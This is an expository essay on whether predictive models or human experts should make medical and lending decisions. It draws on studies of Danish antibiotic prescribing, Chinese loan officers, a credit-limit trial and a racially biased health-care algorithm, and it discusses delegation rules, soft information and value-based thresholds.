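The heart-attack model predicts one outcome. Researchers have also begun to train models that predict almost any event in a patient's medical future. These models learn to predict the next event in a medical record, the same way language models such as ChatGPT learn to predict the next word in a text.

Delphi-2M is one example. Shmatko and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers. The training works as follows:

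1. The researchers turn each person's record into a list of coded events in order of age, such as high blood pressure at 52, diabetes at 58 and a heart attack at 63. They add a few other facts, such as sex, weight and smoking.
2. The model receives the list up to some point, for example the diabetes diagnosis, and gives a probability to each event that could come next.
3. A program compares these probabilities with what did come next. If the model gave the heart attack a probability p, its penalty is −log(p), which is large when p is small.
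4. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this for every event in every record, many times over.

The trained model can then simulate a patient's future. It draws the next event at random according to its predicted probabilities, adds that event to the list and repeats. If 150 of 1,000 simulated futures include a heart attack within ten years, the estimated ten-year risk is 15%.

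Delphi-2M also predicts when the next event will happen, by estimating a yearly rate for each disease. Suppose a patient's rate is 0.02 for a heart attack and 0.08 for all other events together, for a total of 0.10. The probability that the next event will be a heart attack is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. The probability of a year with no event is e^(−0.10), or about 90%.

Delphi-2M covers more than 1,000 diseases. Its average AUC was about 0.76 for UK Biobank participants it had not trained on. Shmatko and colleagues then applied it, without retraining, to the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark, where the average was about 0.67. Some of that drop may come from differences between the two tests, but it is still a reason not to rely on results from the population that supplied the training data. A single blood test of long-term sugar levels predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did, so one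 relevant measurement can be more informative than a lifetime of diagnosis codes.

Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, has worked with far more data. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models on 118 million patients and 115 billion events, including medicines and laboratory results as well as diagnoses. They tested the models on 78 tasks, such as predicting a diagnosis or the course of a disease. The models generally matched or beat models trained for a single task, and they improved with more data and larger model sizes. But the test patients came from the same collection of records as the training patients, so these results are weaker evidence of how a model would perform elsewhere than the Danish test is.

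Both projects predict the next *recorded* event, which is not always the next thing to happen to the patient. A diagnosis enters the record only if the patient sees a doctor and the doctor makes it. People who seldom seek care may therefore look healthier than they are. If emergency doctors miss a certain kind of heart attack, a model that learns from their diagnoses may miss it too. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reduced this problem by also counting deaths, which are officially recorded whether or not a doctor suspected anything.

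### Whether more data lead to better decisions

Researchers in Germany and Denmark have measured how predictions and decisions change as a model receives more kinds of data. They studied Danish patients whose symptoms suggested a urinary tract infection. A laboratory test can show whether a patient has a bacterial infection, but Ribers and Ullrich put the average wait for a result at about three days, and the doctor has to decide at once whether to prescribe an antibiotic. In their sample, doctors immediately prescribed one to 61% of the patients who turned out to have a bacterial infection and to 26% of those who did not. Unnecessary prescriptions help bacteria become resistant.

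Huang, Ribers and Ullrich (2022), in *Assessing the Value of Data for Prediction Policies*, trained models on different combinations of Danish data and worked out how much each combination would have let doctors reduce prescribing. Simple facts such as age and sex greatly improved the predictions, and further data improved them less and less. But the larger reductions in prescribing came from detailed health data. In an earlier version, *The Value of Data for Prediction Policy Problems* (2021), they found that data on patients' backgrounds still improved prescribing a little even when they barely improved the predictions.

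This can happen because a prediction changes a decision only when it crosses the threshold for acting. In an invented example, 40 of 100 patients have an infection, and doctors agree to wait for laboratory results before prescribing whenever the risk is below 10%. A model that uses only age and sex divides the patients into 50 with a risk of 60% and 50 with a risk of 20%. Its AUC is 0.71, but no patient's risk is below 10%, so doctors using the model would not hold back any prescriptions.

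Adding the patients' health records divides the lower-risk group into 30 people with a risk of 30% and 20 people with a risk of 5%. The AUC rises only to 0.74, yet doctors can now wait before treating 20 of the 100 patients. One of those 20 has an infection and will get treatment three days late. Whether 19 fewer unnecessary prescriptions justify that delay is a matter of judgement that more data cannot settle.

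A hospital that judged new data only by the AUC might therefore refuse to pay for the records that would change most decisions. It might also pay for records that make the model more accurate only for patients whose treatment would not change.

The Danish results are calculations from past consultations, and they hold only if doctors follow the rule. Ribers and Ullrich found that even with 1,557 variables, a model deciding every case would not have improved on the doctors' prescribing, so the results do not show that more data would eventually make the doctor unnecessary.

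### From accurate predictions to healthier patients

A prediction helps a patient only if it leads someone to act differently and the new action works. Finding more hidden cases of atrial fibrillation, for example, may not prevent many strokes, even though doctors can prescribe drugs that prevent clots. *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke* (Svendsen et al., 2021) reports a trial of about 6,000 older people, a quarter of whom received an implanted heart monitor. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 32% of the people with a monitor and 12% of the others. But 4.5% of those with a monitor and 5.6% of the others had a stroke or a similar clot, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of the extra cases may have been too mild for treatment to make much difference. The trial did not use a predictive model, but any model that finds hidden atrial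 fibrillation faces the same difficulty.

Evidence on how well clinical models work in practice is mixed. Ogut cites a review of 37 studies of machine-learning tools that support doctors' diagnoses. About half of the measured outcomes improved, but studies that imitated real clinical conditions found no clear improvement.

It can also be difficult to tell how much a prediction contributed to a result. ReachMD's *Digital Stewardship Cut Antibiotic Use for ARIs in Rural Facilities* (2026) describes a digital programme to reduce antibiotic use for acute respiratory infections. Prescribing fell by 39 percentage points compared with facilities that continued as usual, and patients were no more likely to be in hospital with respiratory illness or sepsis within 30 days. The programme combined several measures, so the result is not evidence for any predictive model.

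A few randomised trials have found that a model's warnings save lives. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 16,000 hospital patients in Taiwan. A model estimated each patient's risk of death from an ECG, and doctors in one group received an alert when the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of their patients died, compared with 4.3% of the other doctors' patients. The alert did not tell doctors what was wrong, so they still had to examine the patient and choose a treatment.

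*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) reports a larger effect in a trial covering about 60,000 hospital stays on 74 wards in two American health systems. Some wards used a model called CONCERN, which warns staff that a patient may be getting worse, and the others continued as usual. On the wards with the model, the risk of death at any given time was about 36% lower and stays were about 11% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, probably because staff responded sooner. An effect this large needs confirmation in other hospitals.

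CONCERN mainly uses data on how nurses keep the record, such as whether they are checking a patient's pulse and temperature more often than the schedule requires or writing extra notes at night. Nurses tend to do these things when a patient worries them, sometimes before the measurements look abnormal. The model can combine these signs across a whole ward and alert a doctor to them within the hour, but it depends on bedside nurses noticing something first.

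## The argument that experts hold information the data leave out

People who want to keep experts in the decision argue that no set of records contains everything that matters about a case. Their standard example, which Meehl and his colleagues conceded, is a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema but leaves out a broken leg that the clinician knows about.

The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare. If nobody in the training data had a broken leg, a model could not learn from those data how one affects trips to the cinema, even if it included a variable for it. The clinician can work out the effect from general knowledge. Adding variables therefore only partly protects a model against such surprises.

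Meehl thought such exceptions were narrow. A broken leg is easy to confirm and will almost certainly keep someone at home, but a clinician's feeling that a patient will do well is hard to check and often wrong.

Soft information in lending usually falls somewhere between the two. An officer who hears that a borrower's son will help with the repayments has learned something real, but the son may change his mind, and the officer may struggle to convince anyone else. In 2002 the economist Jeremy Stein built a theory on this second difficulty. If head office cannot check an officer's account of a borrower, it has reason to discount it, and an officer who expects this has little reason to spend time getting to know borrowers. An officer who can approve the loan has more reason to make the effort. The theory therefore implies that a bank that wants soft information should let the people who gather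 it make the lending decisions.

### How reliable a warning has to be

Private information improves a decision only if it is reliable enough to change it for the better. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 10% for each of 1,000 applicants, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%. The model would approve them all. A loan officer then interviews each applicant and looks for a warning sign, such as the imminent loss of the business's largest customer. The sign is present for 30% of the applicants who would default and 5% of those who would repay. (The figures are invented.)

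If the officer finds the sign, the risk becomes

P(default | sign) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 40%.

That is well above the limit, so the officer is right to override the model.

Now suppose the officer also raises a false alarm in 20% of the remaining cases, perhaps because the applicant seems nervous. These alarms are unrelated to repayment. The lender sees only that the officer has issued a warning.

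| | Would default | Would repay | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real warning sign | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| False alarm | 14 | 171 | 8% |
| All warnings | 44 | 216 | 17% |
| No warning | 56 | 684 | 8% |

A warning from this officer implies a default risk of only 17%, which is below the 20% limit, so the lender should approve the loan anyway. A 20% limit implies that each default loses four times what a repaid loan earns. If those amounts are 4,000 and 1,000 yuan, the lender earns 500,000 yuan by following the model alone. Refusing only the 75 applicants with the real sign raises this to 575,000. Refusing everyone the officer warns about lowers it to 460,000, so the officer makes the lender worse off despite having valuable private information. With these figures, overriding the model reduces earnings once false alarms exceed about 13% of the applicants without the real sign.

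The same warnings could still be useful for other applicants. If the officer is equally reliable with riskier people, a warning about an applicant the model puts at 15% raises the risk to about 24%, which is enough to justify a refusal. A warning would also justify refusing anyone else whose predicted risk is above 12%. A lender could therefore ask for the officer's opinion only on applicants near the limit. It could also ask officers for their reasons, so that it can act on the lost customer and ignore the nervous manner.

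### What Danish doctors learned during the consultation

Ribers and Ullrich could check whether doctors' private information was good enough to matter. Every patient in their study of urinary tract infections had a laboratory test, whether or not the doctor prescribed an antibiotic before the result came back. The researchers therefore knew which treated and untreated patients had a bacterial infection, so the treatment decision did not create a selective labels problem.

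Their model predicted the risk of infection at 48,406 consultations in 2011 and 2012, with an AUC of 0.72. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those who received an antibiotic immediately were more likely to have an infection than those who did not. The doctors' decisions therefore contained information that the model's predictions lacked. The difference was largest for patients in the middle of the risk range.

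To compare the model with the doctors, the researchers needed a way to weigh the harm of delayed treatment against the harm of antibiotic resistance. They let α stand for the cost of leaving an infected patient untreated until the test result arrives, and β for the cost of each prescription. The gain from a new prescribing rule is then

α × (change in infections treated at once) − β × (change in prescriptions).

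Nobody knows the right values of α and β, so Ribers and Ullrich looked for rules that immediately treated the same number of infections with fewer prescriptions. Such a rule would be an improvement whatever the values are.

The doctors did better with a short consultation than the model did with years of medical, household and employment records. To treat as many infections as the doctors had, the model alone would have prescribed to everyone with a predicted risk above 40.5%. This would have overturned about 40% of the doctors' decisions, increased antibiotic use by 7.1%, and increased prescriptions to patients without a bacterial infection by 17.9%.

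The researchers then tried to locate the doctors' advantage. For each patient, let y be 1 if the laboratory found bacteria and 0 if it did not, m the model's predicted risk, and d 1 if the doctor prescribed at once and 0 otherwise. Their measure of the doctor's private information is

|y − m| − |y − d|,

the model's error minus the doctor's. If the model gives a patient a 45% risk and the patient turns out to have an infection, the model's error is 0.55. A doctor who prescribed made no error and scores 0.55, while a doctor who waited scores 0.55 − 1 = −0.45.

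On average, doctors scored highest at intermediate levels of predicted risk and below zero at the low and high ends. The measure is flawed because it compares a probability with a yes-or-no decision. Someone who knew only the model's prediction and always chose the more likely answer would score 0.125 on average at a predicted risk of 25%, and zero at 50%. But this bias raises scores away from the middle of the range, so it does not explain why doctors scored highest in the middle.

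Tests in the surgery probably explain part of the pattern. Doctors dipped a test strip in the urine at 72% of consultations and looked at a sample under a microscope at 13%. They did these tests most often at the intermediate risks where their advantage was greatest. The Danish registers record that a doctor did a test, because the doctor charged for it, but usually omit the result. These tests can be very inaccurate, but even a poor test can help when the model's prediction leaves the decision in doubt. Doctors also asked about symptoms, which may have contributed just as much.

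The doctors made serious mistakes despite their private information. Of the 100 treated patients with the lowest predicted risk, 73 had no bacterial infection, and of the 100 untreated patients with the highest predicted risk, 81 did have one. In these cases, the patients' records predicted infection better than what the doctors had seen or heard.

This suggests a *delegation rule*, which specifies the cases that the model decides and those that go to a person. Ribers and Ullrich chose the limits that would reduce antibiotic use most without changing the number of infections treated at once:

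| Predicted risk of infection | What happens |
|---|---|
| 32% or lower | The patient waits for the laboratory result |
| Between 32% and 60% | The doctor decides |
| 60% or higher | The patient gets an antibiotic at once |

The rule would have left 52.8% of decisions to doctors and reversed 15.0% of those they had made. Antibiotic use would have fallen by 8.1%, and prescriptions to patients without a bacterial infection by 20.3%, or about 1,500. The rule would have improved prescribing, although the same model made it worse when it decided every case.

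Under this rule, doctors would treat the same number of infections immediately, but not all in the same patients. About 18% of the patients with an infection had a predicted risk below 32%, and all of them would wait, including some whom their doctors had treated immediately. Other patients would get treatment earlier. Someone who thinks a doctor should never withhold treatment from a patient with obvious symptoms might reject the rule for this reason.

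No clinic has tried the rule, so the 20.3% is a calculation that assumes doctors would comply. The researchers also chose the limits after they knew the test results, although they found that a health service could get similar results by updating the limits often. Doctors who expect the model to overrule them may also examine patients less carefully, and the rule depends on careful examination in the middle range.

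The study covers only patients whose doctors sent a sample to the laboratory. If doctors do this mainly when they are unsure, the study may understate what they know about other patients. Ribers and Ullrich found similar results in clinics that sent samples often and in clinics that seldom did, which makes this less of a worry. There are also signs that radiologists who can read a patient's history, and emergency doctors deciding whom to admit, have private information.

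### A half-hour interview after 20,000 variables

Officers at the Zhejiang lender face a harder test, because they have only a short interview in which to learn something the model's data leave out. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024 with an estimate of what each loan would have earned on the model's terms. The officers were more generous than the model, offering 162,000 yuan on average where it recommended 127,000, charging 14.5% interest where it recommended 18.2%, and giving borrowers about eight more months to repay.

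On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. They increased profit on 52% of loans, but some losses were much larger than the gains. Even after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases, the worst result was a loss of 27% and the best a gain of 11%. A larger loan earns somewhat more interest if the borrower repays but can lose most of the principal if the borrower defaults, so a few bad decisions can cancel out many good ones.

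The average is close to zero, but there are large differences between loans. Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments to identify loans for which the officers had relied on soft information. They also looked for signs of favouritism, pressure and overload. For each kind of loan, the table shows how much more or less the officers contributed to profit than they did on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

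| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 |
| Comment is unusually long | 26.9% | +0.52 |
| Comment discusses suppliers or customers | 2.4% | +0.51 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer approved the loan in the last hour of a Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
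| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 55.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.39 |

One officer noted that a client had a court case pending but was the plaintiff. This is close to a broken-leg case, because a lawsuit normally suggests trouble and knowing that the client is the plaintiff largely removes the concern. Family support is a less clear-cut signal, though it was associated with the largest gain in the table.

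The interview that gives officers this information also exposes them to influences unrelated to repayment. An officer may be lenient towards someone from the same town, or may need another approval before the weekend. Such influences can mislead the officer as the false alarms in the example do, but by giving false reassurance. Chen and colleagues attributed only about a tenth of the variation in profit they could explain to soft information, and a third or more to the difficulty of the application and the officer's tiredness.

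Soft information was associated with larger gains when officers approved applicants the model had recommended refusing. The officers' pay mattered too. In July 2024 the company began basing half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of their past loans. After that, comments about family support and lawsuits were associated with larger gains, and hometown ties no longer had a clear effect. But officers did relatively worse than before on complicated applications, possibly because they were trying to take more into account.

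The profit comparison is weaker than these precise figures suggest, because the model's profit is an estimate. Miao Liu, who carried out the earlier study of how Chinese loan officers use recorded facts, criticised this estimate in slides discussing Chen and colleagues' paper. The estimate assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the model's. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower defaults because the repayments are too high, the study counts the model's smaller loan as a default too, although the borrower might have repaid it. This makes the officers' changes look less harmful than they were.

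Other assumptions may favour the model. Its higher interest rates might have caused more defaults or sent borrowers to another lender, and the main estimate does not account for either possibility. The model had also recommended against making most of the loans. The −0.5% therefore measures the effect of changing the terms, not how much the company would gain or lose by dismissing its officers.

The data also contain only approved loans, so they leave out vetoes like the one in the worked example, although vetoes may be the most useful thing an officer does. Liu thinks this omission probably exaggerates the benefit of soft information, because the sample includes officers' favourable impressions only when they were strong enough to lead to an approval. Liu suggested that the company count the applicants whom the model accepted and officers refused. If these make up less than 5% of applicants,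 there is little to worry about, but 20% or 30% would call for much more caution.

### A trial that gave lenders more freedom

A randomised trial can avoid some of these problems, because it compares lenders who have more freedom to depart from a model with similar lenders who have less. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a trial with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay for goods after delivery. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company that scores customers and recommends how much credit each should get. Its model learned from millions of past transactions, along with financial statements and other data.

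In November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider on the Credit2B website that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. The researchers asked them in the instructions to use it for their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommendation. Suppliers did not know they were in an experiment.

Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations without lending more overall. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, mostly moving credit from the safest customers to those with lower scores. Late payments by their customers nevertheless fell by 13% more than late payments to the other suppliers over the following two months, and fewer of their customers' debts went to collection agencies.

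The improvement came almost entirely from private companies without social media accounts, about which public information is scarce. The slider made no detectable difference for publicly listed companies or for private companies with social media accounts. This pattern is consistent with suppliers having facts about obscure customers that Credit2B lacked. The suppliers' notes give some idea of these facts. In one, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

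Where several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider had more late payments. They also had a larger increase in total orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The order figures don't show which customers placed the orders, so this is only a possible explanation.

Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, accepted that the slider had changed lending but doubted that it had led suppliers to use private information. All the suppliers could already depart from the recommended limits, and usually did. The slider may simply have reminded them that they could. If suppliers had been using what they had learned about customers over the years, they should have made the largest adjustments for long-standing customers. In the paper's figures, however, adjustments were nearly three times as large for newer customers. They also appeared larger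 for listed companies, which publish their accounts, than for private ones.

The comparison with listed companies is the weaker part of the objection, because few companies were listed and Costello and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The result for new customers is harder to dismiss. When asked about it, suppliers told the researchers that they make many enquiries at the start of a relationship. The model also has few transactions to use at that point, which leaves more room to improve on it. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the suppliers' advantage came from recent enquiries and depended little on long acquaintance.

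On either account, suppliers who departed further from the model did better, which is hard to explain if their adjustments were random. But the trial cannot show that better predictions caused the improvement. The suppliers with the slider might also have watched their customers more closely. Costello and colleagues could not observe this, though the seven suppliers who answered their questions reported no change in staffing. Two months is also a short time to judge a credit decision. Predicting the later payments on a long loan is harder, and a bank officer usually has less contact with a borrower than a supplier who delivers goods every few weeks has with a customer.

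### Recording what only the expert used to know

A clinic could send each dipstick test result to the national register, and a lender could buy court records of who sued whom. People who want the model to decide can therefore accept all of this evidence and reply that the expert's advantage is temporary.

For example, a bank that had lent to a small firm for years once knew things about the firm's payments that other banks did not. Sutherland (2018), in *Does credit reporting lead to a decline in relationship lending?*, studied lenders that joined a credit bureau at different times and began to share firms' payment records. Firms could then change lenders more easily, especially if they were young or small or had never defaulted. Lenders moved away from long relationships and gave new customers shorter contracts. The study is about how lenders deal with firms, so it does not show that lenders'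 credit decisions improved.

The slider trial may contain a more recent example. Suppliers could not improve on the model for private companies with social media accounts, and Costello and colleagues suggest this is because such models now use information from sources such as social media. But Credit2B keeps the details of its model secret, and companies with an online presence may be easier to assess for other reasons.

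Some information that seems to be known only to experts is already on record. In *Managers Versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) studied a large US bank where a formula gave each business borrower a risk rating from 1 to 15 and a manager then adjusted it. The managers were supposed to use their experience and softer facts that the formula left out. The researchers trained several models on 37,449 of these ratings to predict the manager's final decision, and the best model matched it more than 95% of the time.

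Managers changed the rating of more than a third of the borrowers whom the formula rated 9, the most common rating, so a habit of leaving the rating alone does not fully explain why the final ratings were predictable. The companies' financial figures contributed most to predicting the final ratings, which suggests that managers were largely reprocessing recorded facts. However, some borrowers appear more than 50 times in the data, and their ratings may be easier to predict than a new borrower's.

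The remaining predictors included grades for the quality of a company's management and for how the company had behaved in a downturn, such as whether it warned the bank of trouble in advance. The model could replace the manager's final adjustment, but somebody at the bank still had to make these judgments before the model could use them.

Harding and Vasconcelos also deliberately ignored whether the loans were repaid, partly because fewer than 1% ended in default. A model that copies managers will copy their mistakes. If managers occasionally discover a broken leg, those cases are likely to be among the few the model fails to match, and they could be worth more to the bank than all the routine adjustments it matches.

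Free text can record soft information without reducing it to a grade. The Zhejiang lender's model already uses language models and image recognition, and the lender's officers type their reasons for each decision into the company's system. Chen and colleagues report that what the officers write is associated with higher profit, so a future model trained on the comments could probably take over some of the officers' contribution. In hospitals, the CONCERN system already uses nurses' record-keeping as a signal of their worries.

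It is hard to record a consultation in full. A complaint of pain means little until a doctor has asked where it is, how bad it is and when it started, and Ribers and Ullrich note that doctors vary widely in how much of this they write down. Privacy law and incompatible computer systems also make it hard to combine notes from different clinics. A transcript would preserve everything the patient said, but the patient would have answered only the questions the doctor thought to ask.

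A lender that recorded every interview and let the model decide would therefore still need someone to conduct the interviews. Officers who no longer decide anything may also stop asking difficult questions, which is the problem in Stein's theory. Once borrowers learn that having a helpful son lowers the price of a loan, more of them may mention one. An officer's scepticism about such claims may be harder to automate than note-taking.

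Language models weaken one part of Meehl's argument. They learn from ordinary text how a broken leg affects someone's plans, so they may be able to take it into account even if the lender's or hospital's records contain no similar case. But someone still has to find out about the broken leg and include it in the model's input.

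## The argument that people contribute judgement and accountability, and what the law requires

Lenders and hospitals may one day record much of what their experts now know. That would weaken the case for involving experts because of their private information. A third argument for human involvement does not depend on extra facts. Its supporters say that, however accurate the prediction is, someone must decide how good or bad each outcome would be, and someone must answer for the decision.

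### Prediction and judgement as separate tasks

In the standard theory of decisions, a person chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world θ, such as whether a borrower will default. The payoff u(x, θ) measures how good the result of that action would be in that state. The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff:

expected payoff of x = sum over all θ of P(θ) × u(x, θ).

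A better prediction improves the probabilities P(θ). The theory normally takes the payoffs as given, but in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) assume that a person has to work them out, which takes time and effort. They call this work judgement.

One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. Unless the bank is certain whether the payment is fraudulent, it needs to know the probability of fraud, how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer, and how bad it would be to pay a thief. A fraud model gives the bank only the probability.

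Their mathematical model shows how the two tasks interact. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely forms of a disease. The usual drug is worth 6 to the patient in either case. A stronger drug has different side effects in each form, and it is worth either 10 or 0, depending on how much the patient would mind them. Until someone thinks this through with the patient, 10 and 0 are equally likely for each form. These figures are invented. The table shows the expected value of the best choice.

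| | Form of the disease unknown | Model identifies the form |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody works out what the stronger drug is worth | 6 | 6 |
| Doctor and patient work it out | 7 | 8 |

If nobody works out the payoffs, the stronger drug is worth 5 on average whichever form the patient has, so the doctor stays with the usual drug and even a perfect prediction is useless. If the doctor and patient work out the payoffs without a prediction, they switch drugs only if the stronger one suits the patient in both forms, which happens a quarter of the time. With a prediction, they need to consider only the form the patient has, and the stronger drug is the better choice half the time. Judgement is therefore worth 1 point without the prediction and 2 points with it. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement usually reinforce each other in this way.

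This theory assumes rather than proves that only people can exercise judgement. Agrawal and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that AI systems could not work out what people value, except in very simple settings. That argument was more convincing in 2019 than it is now, because a language model can ask a patient what worries them about an operation and turn the answers into rough payoffs. The values still come from the patient, but it is less clear that a doctor has to collect them.

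Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), also qualifies the idea that better predictions will make human judgement more valuable. It separates the ability to spot an opportunity to start or improve a process from the ability to know which action is best in a given situation. In their model, tools that help people think always make the first ability more valuable, but may not do the same for the second, the one a loan officer or doctor uses to decide a case. Agrawal still maintains in an interview (Euchner and Agrawal, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) that only people can weigh values and trade-offs, but even if he is right, employers may not need more people to do it.

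### How values move a threshold

Suppose a lender earns 1,000 when a borrower repays and loses 5,000 when a borrower defaults. As in the earlier lending example, a loan makes money on average if the probability of default is below gain / (gain + loss), which here is 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%. The lender therefore refuses an applicant with a 20% risk of default.

So far, a refusal costs nothing. But most applicants with a 20% risk would have repaid, and a refusal may cost them a chance to keep a business open. Suppose the lender decides to count each refusal of someone who would have repaid as a loss of 500. Refusing then has an expected value of −(1 − p) × 500, and the lender should make the loan if the loan's expected profit is higher than that:

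(1 − p) × 1,000 − p × 5,000 > −(1 − p) × 500.

This holds when p is below 1,500/6,500, or 23.1%. The applicant with a 20% risk now gets the loan, although nobody has learned anything new about them. Counting the harm to people who are wrongly refused raises the limit, whereas counting the harm to a borrower's family lowered it in an earlier example. A credit model cannot show which of these harms the lender should count.

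In medicine, the right threshold can differ between patients. Agrawal and colleagues quote a sample report in which a model gives a mass in a patient's liver a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Suppose two patients of the same age and health receive this report and have to decide whether to have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a piece of the mass for testing. The first thinks the benefit of finding a cancer now would be nine times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy, so a biopsy makes sense for this patient if the risk is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The second dreads the procedure and is the only carer for a disabled husband, so she thinks the benefit would be only one and a half times the harm. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. At a risk of 33.3%, the first patient should have the biopsy and the second should wait.

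The doctor has to ask the patients how much each outcome matters to them, which the model's data probably leave out. Their answers do not change the 33.3%, so what the doctor learns counts as judgement and not as private information about the disease.

A radiologist often reports on a scan without discussing treatment with the patient. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether the radiologist is the right person to weigh the payoffs, or whether someone later in the process should do it. If a model reads the scan as well as the radiologist does, the need for judgement is a much stronger reason to keep the doctor who talks to the patient than to keep a second reading of the scan.

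### Choosing what to predict

People also exercise judgement when they decide what a model should predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, shows how much can depend on this choice. It examined a model that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs for programmes that offered extra care. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the model automatically identified patients whose risk scores were in the 97th percentile or above, and flagged those between the 55th and 96th percentiles for possible enrolment, depending on what their doctors said.

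Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26% more chronic illnesses on average. The model's scores predicted the cost of each patient's care, and they did so about equally accurately for both groups. But Black patients were less likely to receive treatment, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the model automatically identified, and the researchers calculated that without the bias they would have made up 46.5%.

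The designers had chosen cost as a convenient measure, and it seemed reasonable because sicker people usually cost more. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a conventional evaluation would not have revealed the mistake, because cost would have counted as a reliable measure and the model would have passed.

Giving this model more data would not have solved the problem, and could have made it worse. For example, the designers could have added the distance from each patient's home to the nearest clinic. People who live far away may get less care and therefore cost less, so this variable would improve the predictions of cost. But it would also lower the scores of sick people who have trouble reaching a doctor. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies how the choice of variables affects which patients these care programmes reach.

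The researchers took their findings to the model's manufacturer, which found the same bias in a national set of more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions. This removed 86% of the bias according to Chicago Booth, or 84% according to HealthExec. The original study covered one model at one academic medical centre, so it does not show how common the problem is, but Chicago Booth reports that other models for the same purpose typically predict cost too.

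Human judgement both caused and largely fixed this problem, in each case through people's work on the model as a whole. A doctor reviewing one flagged patient at a time could recommend that patient for the programme, but had no way to compare thousands of Black and White patients with equal scores.

Lenders face a similar choice about what to predict. Many models predict default. A model can also predict the profit on a loan, which depends on the interest rate as well, or it could predict whether the borrower will have to skip meals or sell a car to keep up the payments. A borrower who does this but repays in full is still a success by the first two measures.

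### Why not settle the values once?

If judgement consists of setting payoffs and choosing targets, a lender or hospital could do it once and write the result into the system. A credit committee could decide that a wrongful refusal counts as a loss of 500, and the model could apply the 23.1% limit to everyone. If individual officers set the limit instead, one might use 16.7% and another 23.1%, and an applicant with a 20% risk would get a loan or a refusal depending on who opened the file.

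Some of the cases in earlier sections fit this description. The Danish antibiotics study involved a trade-off between the harm from delaying treatment and the harm from prescribing, and a health service could set the weight of each for the whole country. The Zhejiang lender brought back its loan officers, but it might have achieved some of the same aims by changing how much risk its automated system accepted.

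Agrawal and colleagues accept that people can encode their judgement in a machine. They think this makes self-driving vehicles possible, because once the system has predicted what is around the vehicle, it is fairly easy to describe what the vehicle should do in each situation. In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) say that people exercise judgement when they cannot describe the aim of a set of decisions in code. The case for reviewing individual decisions therefore depends on what a policy cannot include.

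One reply is that nobody can think through every situation in advance. Agrawal and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Jean Tirole, who observed that two companies signing a contract could easily foresee a rise in the price of oil, but may not think of it or may find it too much trouble to provide for. They go on to suggest that three kinds of situation will call for different treatment:

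- **Common situations.** People already know the best action, so they can program a machine to take it.
- **Less common situations that the model can still predict.** Nobody has worked out the payoffs beforehand, so a person does so when the case comes up.
- **Rare situations that the model cannot predict.** Nobody knows enough to improve on a cautious default action, and a machine can apply a default as well as a person can.

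They present this as speculation, but it challenges the common belief that people should handle the strangest cases. It also suggests that the middle group may not last, because each time a person decides such a case, the organisation can study the decision and perhaps turn it into a rule.

Patients' individual preferences are a stronger reply, at least in medicine. No hospital policy can set one correct threshold for both patients with the liver mass, because the right threshold depends on each patient's values. A hospital could adjust the threshold for each patient using a questionnaire. That would work for people who know what they want, but many patients form a view only when they talk through what a biopsy or a late diagnosis would mean for them. The argument is weaker in lending, where the lender bears most of the loss and applicants have good reason to want the same limit for everyone.

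People may also need someone to complain to. One client of the Zhejiang lender, for example, was the plaintiff in a pending court case. If a model refused this client because of the lawsuit, the client could explain the mistake to a person with the power to correct it. That person would not need to predict default better than the model, because the client would supply the missing fact. This is a good reason to offer appeals, but it does not require a review of applicants who have no complaint. Appeals also work only if applicants know why the lender refused them.

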